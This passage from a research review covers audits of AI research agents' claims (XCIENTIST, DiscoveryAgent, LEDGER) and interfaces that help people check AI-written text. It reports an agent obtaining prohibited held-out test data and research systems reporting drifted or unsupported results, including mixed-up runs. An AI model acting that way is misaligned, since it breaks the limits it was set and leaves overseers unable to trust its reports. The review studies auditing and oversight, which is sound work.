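| Evidence to idea | The cited source and the reason given for a design | A finding that holds only under certain conditions appears as general support |
| Idea to implementation | The method described and the code that ran | A system reported that a technique helped on one task and harmed two others, but it had mixed up the runs with and without the technique |
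| Experiment to claim | The completed experiments and the conclusion | A system claimed that a technique made training more stable, but had no measure of stability |

Not every claim needs all three. If R_t(c) is the set of relations that claim c needs at stage t of the research, and B_t(c) is the evidence attributed to it, then an accepted claim has drifted if

r(c, B_t(c)) = 0 for at least one relation r in R_t(c)

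where 0 means that the relation fails.

A system can change its plan without drift if it updates its claims to match. In one project, XCIENTIST was supposed to add corrections to an existing traffic-forecasting model, Graph WaveNet. Its first attempt replaced the model and did worse, with an average error of 1.723 against 1.588. Presenting that result as a test of the planned addition would have been drift, but XCIENTIST kept it as part of the design's history and restored the original model in later versions.

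Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three other systems on three research tasks. For each relation, an audit sorted the relevant claims into supported, drifted and unverifiable, where "unverifiable" means that the records were insufficient to decide. With D drifted claims, U unverifiable ones and N claims in total, they define the audit claim drift rate as

CDR = (D + U) / N

XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons, ranging from 3.6% to 16.7%. The other systems ranged from 10% to 100%. The combined rate hides an important difference, however, which is visible when the counts for all tasks and relations are added together. (A claim that needs two relations counts twice.)

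| System | Records checked | Drifted | Unverifiable | Drifted after a second review | Unverifiable after a second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) | 3 (0.8%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) | 7 (5.7%) |

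In the first audit, EvoScientist and XCIENTIST had almost the same share of confirmed drift. Nearly all of the difference between their claim drift rates came from missing records, which the metric's name obscures. In the second review, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence on the 198 unverifiable records. It found support for most of the claims, but also more drift in the three systems other than XCIENTIST. That makes XCIENTIST's advantage look more like a real difference in accuracy, although the second review didn't recheck the records that the first audit had settled.

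Language models did most of the judging. One extracted and assessed the claims, while a program checked that its quotations existed and recalculated some figures. People reviewed only 20 selected records and kept 14 of the automated labels. The automated audit had called ten of the 20 unverifiable, but reviewers settled five of those by finding run records or results that the audit had not examined, so whether a record was labeled unverifiable often depended on how thorough the search had been.

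Drift also varies widely in importance. One XCIENTIST claim counted as drifted because it reported improvements of 1.06–1.75% when the data showed 1.05–1.76%. The AI-Scientist-v2 claim that mixed up the runs counted the same.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence graph, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. XCIENTIST differs from the other systems in many ways, and the audit used each system's own claims. For evidence-to-idea relations, it covered 103 claims from XCIENTIST and only 17 to 22 from each of the others. XCIENTIST's developers also designed the audit, and they based it on the relations their system records. A fairer test would run XCIENTIST repeatedly with and without its graph and give the auditor the same access to evidence each time.

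### Finding corrupted claims in DiscoveryAgent's records

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by planting errors, so nobody had to judge which claims were wrong. The DiscoveryAgent system carries out research in rounds, and a scientist can choose the next hypothesis after each round. It saves a checkpoint and a readable account of the result for every task it gives to a helper agent, and it keeps every version of its code. A separate audit agent can search this record but can't change it.

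The test used reports on classifying stars whose brightness varies. The researchers took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The eight kinds of alteration included changing a number, removing a limitation and claiming a check that never took place. They did the same with reports from Kosmos, another AI research system, and from an ordinary coding agent that had worked on the task in a loop. For each system, they repeated this with five different selections of claims.

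An AI auditor then read the claims and the matching research record, and labelled each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain. A program compared these labels with the list of alterations and counted an altered claim as caught only if the auditor had labelled it "misrepresented". Claude models had made the alterations, so the researchers used three versions of GPT-5.6 as auditors.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest auditor, had an average F1 score of 0.965 when it checked DiscoveryAgent's claims against that system's research record. Scores were lower with the other two systems' records, and the gap was wider for weaker auditors. When Sol had only the report, its score on DiscoveryAgent's claims fell to 0.268. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.667, because half had been altered to make them false, so Sol evidently flagged few of the altered claims without the record.

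The missed errors suggest that the other records were harder to use because their evidence was spread out. Kosmos's report put the share of stars with data in one colour band at 58.7%, but the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught this, because the true value was in a separate file that the data summary pointed to. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors whose report had this alteration missed it. The evidence was in the record, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

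Queen and colleagues kept the auditor the same and changed the record, which comes closer to isolating the record's effect than the XCIENTIST comparison does. However, the three records came from different research projects with different claims. AI graders who didn't know which system a claim came from rated how hard each alteration was to spot, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for these ratings. A more convincing test would give some auditors the organised checkpoints from one DiscoveryAgent run and others the same material as a plain log. The paper doesn't include such a test, and Queen and colleagues say they couldn't afford comprehensive tests of the system's separate parts.

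The test also measures only whether a report matches its record. If DiscoveryAgent made a mistake in its analysis and reported the result faithfully, the correct label was "supported".

As with the flags in Chen and colleagues' test, a smaller share of the auditor's flags would be correct in an ordinary report, where most claims are sound. As a rough illustration, if 5% of a report's claims were false, and the auditor caught 96.5% of those and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the sound ones, about 59% of its flags would be correct.

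The audit agent also helped with an error that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict the effects of changes to proteins, and its instructions prohibited it from obtaining the data reserved for the final test. The audit agent traced some of the predictions DiscoveryAgent was using to a download of that data and identified the round in which the download happened. The researchers tightened the restrictions and resumed from the checkpoint at the end of round 5. In a small trial, human reviewers with the audit agent found more planted errors than reviewers without it. However, the second group was not allowed to use any AI tools, so the trial can't separate the value of the record from the value of having an AI to search it.

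### Reading a session backwards with LEDGER

XCIENTIST and DiscoveryAgent keep their records as part of their own research process. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that builds a record for an agent that wasn't designed to keep one. They tested it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It works in five steps:

1. Small programs called hooks run at set moments, such as before and after each tool call. They log the event and copy the session's transcript.
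2. An ordinary program turns the transcript into Trace Records, such as messages, tool calls and results, each with a link to the original text.
3. A language model groups these into Evidence Nodes. A command and its output form one node, for example, and a file or plot gets a node of its own.
4. The model groups the Evidence Nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.
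5. The model adds links that show how one item frames, uses, produces, informs or supports another, or which check tested it.

A reviewer starts at the final claim and follows the links back. In the first of two demonstrations, an agent analysed hourly air-quality data and reported when each pollutant usually peaked. The graph led from that claim to the agent's report, tables and plot, then to the script that made them. It also showed that the script first failed because a software package was missing, and that the agent repaired it and ran it again. A table of missing data appeared beside the results, so the reviewer could check whether there was enough data to support them.

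In the second demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. Its first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote a new test for it. The final message mentioned only one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

These demonstrations show how the tool works, but not how well it works. Kim and colleagues interpreted both sessions themselves. Nobody measured how many links were wrong or missing, timed reviewers, or compared the graph with the plain transcript, so the graph's own effect is unknown. Only the first two steps follow fixed rules. The researchers warn that the structure built on those steps may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and propose rebuilding the graph from the same session several times to see whether it changes.

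LEDGER also has no "contradicts" link. If a test result counts against a claim, the graph can show that a check took place, but the reviewer has to open the node to see that it failed.

Someone could apply the AAR measures to these graphs, but high coverage would show only that the links exist, as would a pass from Moghaddam's validation kernel. An auditor would still have to open the Trace Records behind a random sample of those links.

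## Showing claims and evidence to readers

Most people who rely on an AI-written report will look only at what appears beside the text, though an auditor may be willing to open dozens of records. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows researchers which claims in an AI's answer match claims in scientific papers. In a test, 26 researchers trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but they left about as much of the AI's text unchanged as they did without it.

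### How PaperTrail links answers to papers

PaperTrail works in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through each paper a paragraph at a time and writes out its claims. For each claim, a program collects sentences from the same paper with a similar meaning as possible evidence.
2. When a user asks a question, a language model writes an answer of up to 300 words. A second model call splits the answer into claims and evidence and copies their exact wording, so that a program can highlight them.
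3. The system narrows the papers' claims to those relevant to the question. Gemini then pairs each claim in the answer with any paper claim that makes the same assertion. A program also flags evidence in the answer that bears little resemblance to the papers' evidence.

The reader sees the answer with its claims highlighted and a column of cards beside it. Teal cards show claims from the papers that the answer included, and red cards show relevant claims that it left out. Clicking a claim in the answer greys out everything except that claim and its evidence, and marks the matching card. If a claim in the answer matches nothing in the papers, the interface flags it as unsupported. A bar at the top shows how many of the papers' relevant claims the answer included.

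The bar measures completeness, so an answer that covered every relevant claim would fill it even if the answer also contained three invented claims. Red cards don't necessarily mean anything is wrong, since a 300-word answer has to leave things out.

Showing omissions could help with a claim like C1, that Library X version 4 encrypts stored data by default. Suppose PaperTrail had the vendor's page and the version 4.2 test log instead of papers. It might well match the vendor's claim about version 4.1 to C1, because its matching instructions allow minor differences in specificity. The finding of unencrypted files would probably appear on a red card labeled "omitted". Readers would then see the finding, which ordinary citations would not ensure, but the card would not show that it conflicts with C1. PaperTrail has no category for counterevidence and no expiry conditions.

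### How accurate the matching is

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested claim extraction on 50 passages from each of two existing collections. In biomedical abstracts where people had marked the claims, the system found 88% of them. In paragraphs where an older language model had written the reference claims, it found 62%. Of the claims the system extracted, 63% from the abstracts and 69% from the paragraphs matched a reference claim. Those two figures are probably too low, because the system splits claims more finely than the references do, and most of the unmatched claims the researchers inspected were valid.

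The paper doesn't report how often the matching stage was right, although that stage decides which claims look supported. An "unsupported" flag can mean either that the AI invented the claim or that the system filtered out the supporting claim from the source paper, and readers can't easily tell which.

### The study with 26 researchers

The participants were scientists and engineers at NASA. Each did two editing tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with a baseline interface, in an order that varied between people. In the baseline, clicking a highlighted sentence showed the source passage, much as in commercial AI tools.

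Both tasks started with an AI-written draft of about 300 words. The first draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the second defended one of those papers against likely criticism from reviewers. Participants could question an AI about the papers before editing, and the instructions suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task.

The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

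reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The count ignores common words such as "the", and a score of 1 means the participant did not change the draft. Confidence is the average of two ratings, one for the participant's own edits and one for the final text.

| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 | d = 0.44 |
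| Confidence (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 | d = 0.14 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 | r = 0.23 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 | r = 0.52 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 | d = 0.03 |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 | r = 0.35 |

Here d is a difference measured in standard deviations and r is a rank-based measure, both given as absolute values. Only trust and usability differed significantly, and both were lower with PaperTrail.

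*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they studied scepticism, verification or reliance. These do not always change together. PaperTrail, for example, made people more sceptical and may have led them to click on more evidence, but it had no detectable effect on how much of the AI's text they kept.

Most participants liked the idea of checking individual claims, but more than half complained about the time limit, and one called the system "excruciatingly slow". Another found the interface cluttered on a small laptop, where some windows showed only a line or two of text. A third participant didn't believe everything the AI wrote but considered it close enough for the task.

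### Why people trusted the AI less but kept its text

Participants most often mentioned time pressure as the explanation. A question typed from scratch took about 90 seconds to answer, so four would have taken six of the 20 minutes. But everyone had the same target for both tasks, so the study can't show whether people would have edited more with more time.

The evidence for clutter is mixed. People found PaperTrail harder to use but didn't report a higher workload. Those who rated it more usable didn't edit noticeably more than the others (the correlation between usability and reliance was 0.16). With source links, people who found the interface more usable edited less (the correlation was 0.50). A tidier PaperTrail might therefore not lead to more editing, although correlations among 26 people are imprecise.

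The most serious problem is that the reliance score counts edits, not corrected errors. In a draft with 200 counted words and one false number, a participant who fixed only the number would score 0.995, which means almost complete reliance on the AI. One who rewrote half the words for style and kept the false number would score 0.5. One participant in the study made no edits but used the chat to check the AI's accuracy. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so people using PaperTrail may have corrected more errors, fewer or the same number. The researchers also suggest that some people left text alone because they trusted PaperTrail to warn them about problems.

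The sample was small too. A paired study of 26 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.57 standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed a modest effect on editing. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, including some who reported that slow responses kept them from engaging with the information. That makes the results less informative about how people behave when a tool is slow.

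The fall in trust may partly reflect annoyance with PaperTrail rather than doubts about the AI's claims. The survey asked about the AI model, but participants may not have separated the model from the interface. People who gave low usability ratings also tended to give low trust ratings, with correlations above 0.7 for both interfaces.

### Measuring caught errors

Planting errors in the text would avoid the main problem with the reliance score. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) had 77 people complete three tasks with an AI that gave them plausible misinformation, and measured how much the misinformation influenced each final answer. People who relied too heavily on the AI kept returning to its responses, while those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully first and work more independently after checking.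 A high click count is therefore not good evidence of careful checking unless researchers know what people clicked on.

Catching more planted errors isn't enough either, because an interface could simply make people suspicious of everything. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses a method that can detect this. It compared several kinds of AI help for judging whether a theme was present in a text, and measured people's ability to tell the two cases apart separately from their readiness to answer "yes". The first measure is

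d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For claims, a hit is a false claim that the reader rejects, and a false alarm is a true claim that the reader rejects.

In a hypothetical example, readers with source links reject 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones. With a new display, they reject 75% of false claims and 35% of true ones. They catch more errors, but their sensitivity (d′) is about 1.1 in both cases, so the display has made them more suspicious without making them better at telling true claims from false ones.

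### Showing arguments for and against

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a display can help people resist an AI's errors. The researchers asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the section of German law that each post broke. One group saw a single AI recommendation with a reason, another saw AI arguments for and against several sections with no recommendation, and a third had no AI help. In both groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

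| Result | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference when the AI was right could be chance. Taking the percentages at face value, the second display is better overall if the AI's error rate e satisfies

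0.82(1 − e) + 0.74e > 0.867(1 − e) + 0.46e

which is true when e is above about 14%. A reader who usually sees sound claims might therefore do slightly better with a recommendation, at the cost of accepting more of the AI's mistakes.

Although people's choices improved, the reasons they wrote were no better with either kind of AI help than without any. The study also removed the recommendation and added opposing arguments at the same time, so it can't show which change helped.

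Offering alternatives without arguments seems to help readers less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. The display helped people recognise correct answers, but there was no clear evidence that it helped them catch wrong ones.

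### Asking a question before acceptance

A cognitive forcing function makes people think before they can continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on 214 people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. An assumptions prompt asked what the AI had taken for granted in at least one step of its plan. A what-if prompt asked which step was most critical and what would happen if it failed or changed. Other groups got both prompts or neither. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing step, and the researchers counted how often people accepted the flawed work.

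People accepted flawed work least often with the assumptions prompt and most often with the what-if prompt, a significant difference. But the assumptions prompt did not differ significantly from having no prompt, which is the comparison that matters most to a designer. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions prompt were 0.45 times the odds with no prompt. The raw averages show the opposite, and the paper doesn't resolve the disagreement. Its conclusion that the assumptions prompt most effectively reduced overreliance is therefore stronger than its evidence.

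People rated the combination of both prompts as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't significantly reduce their acceptance of flawed work. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant used the assumptions prompt to notice that a plan relied on information missing from the source material. Prompts can help some people find some errors, even if the average benefit is uncertain.

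Other evidence is more favourable. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people followed correct suggestions more often and incorrect ones less often after the AI began asking them questions, although they still tended to follow the incorrect ones. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced overreliance. People tended to find the most effective ones frustrating.

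### Sources and expressions of uncertainty

Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise several 2025 experiments on simpler displays. In one, explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on incorrect answers. This may help explain PaperTrail's results, because its baseline already had source links and the study measured only what claim-level matching added.

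One experiment found that highlighting an AI's confidence helped people catch errors. In another, marking uncertain words reduced overreliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the exact wording. A warning can therefore change what people do as well as how they feel, but it may also make them less willing to accept sound claims.

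### What to put beside a claim

These results suggest designs for a ledger, though none of the experiments tested displays of stale claims or recorded conflicts between sources. The table applies these designs to C1 and to C2, the claim that the product built on Library X meets the storage requirement.

| Design choice | What the reader might see (invented) | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
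| Start with a short status and open the details on request | "Disputed: a test of version 4.2 found unencrypted files" | Untested; Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest something similar |
| Put the evidence for and against side by side | The vendor's passage and the test log, each with its version number | Indirect: opposing arguments helped people choose a section of law |
| Require an action before approval | "Which version of Library X does the product use?" | Mixed, and not tested on ledger entries |
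| Show what made a claim stale | "Last checked on version 4.2; the vendor has since released 4.3" | Untested |
| Carry a warning to dependent claims | Beside C2: "Depends on a disputed claim" | Untested |

A claim's short status should name the problem, because a single confidence label would hide it. It may be better to leave routine claims unmarked so that warnings stand out. But readers could assume an unmarked claim has been verified when nobody has checked it, so unchecked claims need their own mark.

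In Sekwenz and colleagues' study, more than half of the people chose wrongly when the AI recommended the wrong choice. A single verdict above the evidence for a disputed claim could have the same effect. Showing both sides first avoids this, but boxes of the same size can make weak and strong evidence look equally strong. Each piece of evidence should therefore show its source and scope, and the display should state what would settle the dispute.

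Colouring a stale claim red, like a refuted one, could lead readers to reject it even if it is true. A small date could be easy to miss. Naming the change that made the claim stale gives readers something to check. In Nakayashiki's experiment, seeing the newer record helped AI agents far more than seeing dates did. People may behave differently, so this is worth testing with human readers.

Required questions are best kept for claims that someone is about to act on, since people asked about every sentence would soon answer without thinking. The question should also be specific to the claim's evidence. A person can answer "Have you reviewed this claim?" with one click, whereas answering the table's question about C2 requires looking up which version of Library X the product uses. If the answer is 4.2, the display can show the failed test before the person approves C2.
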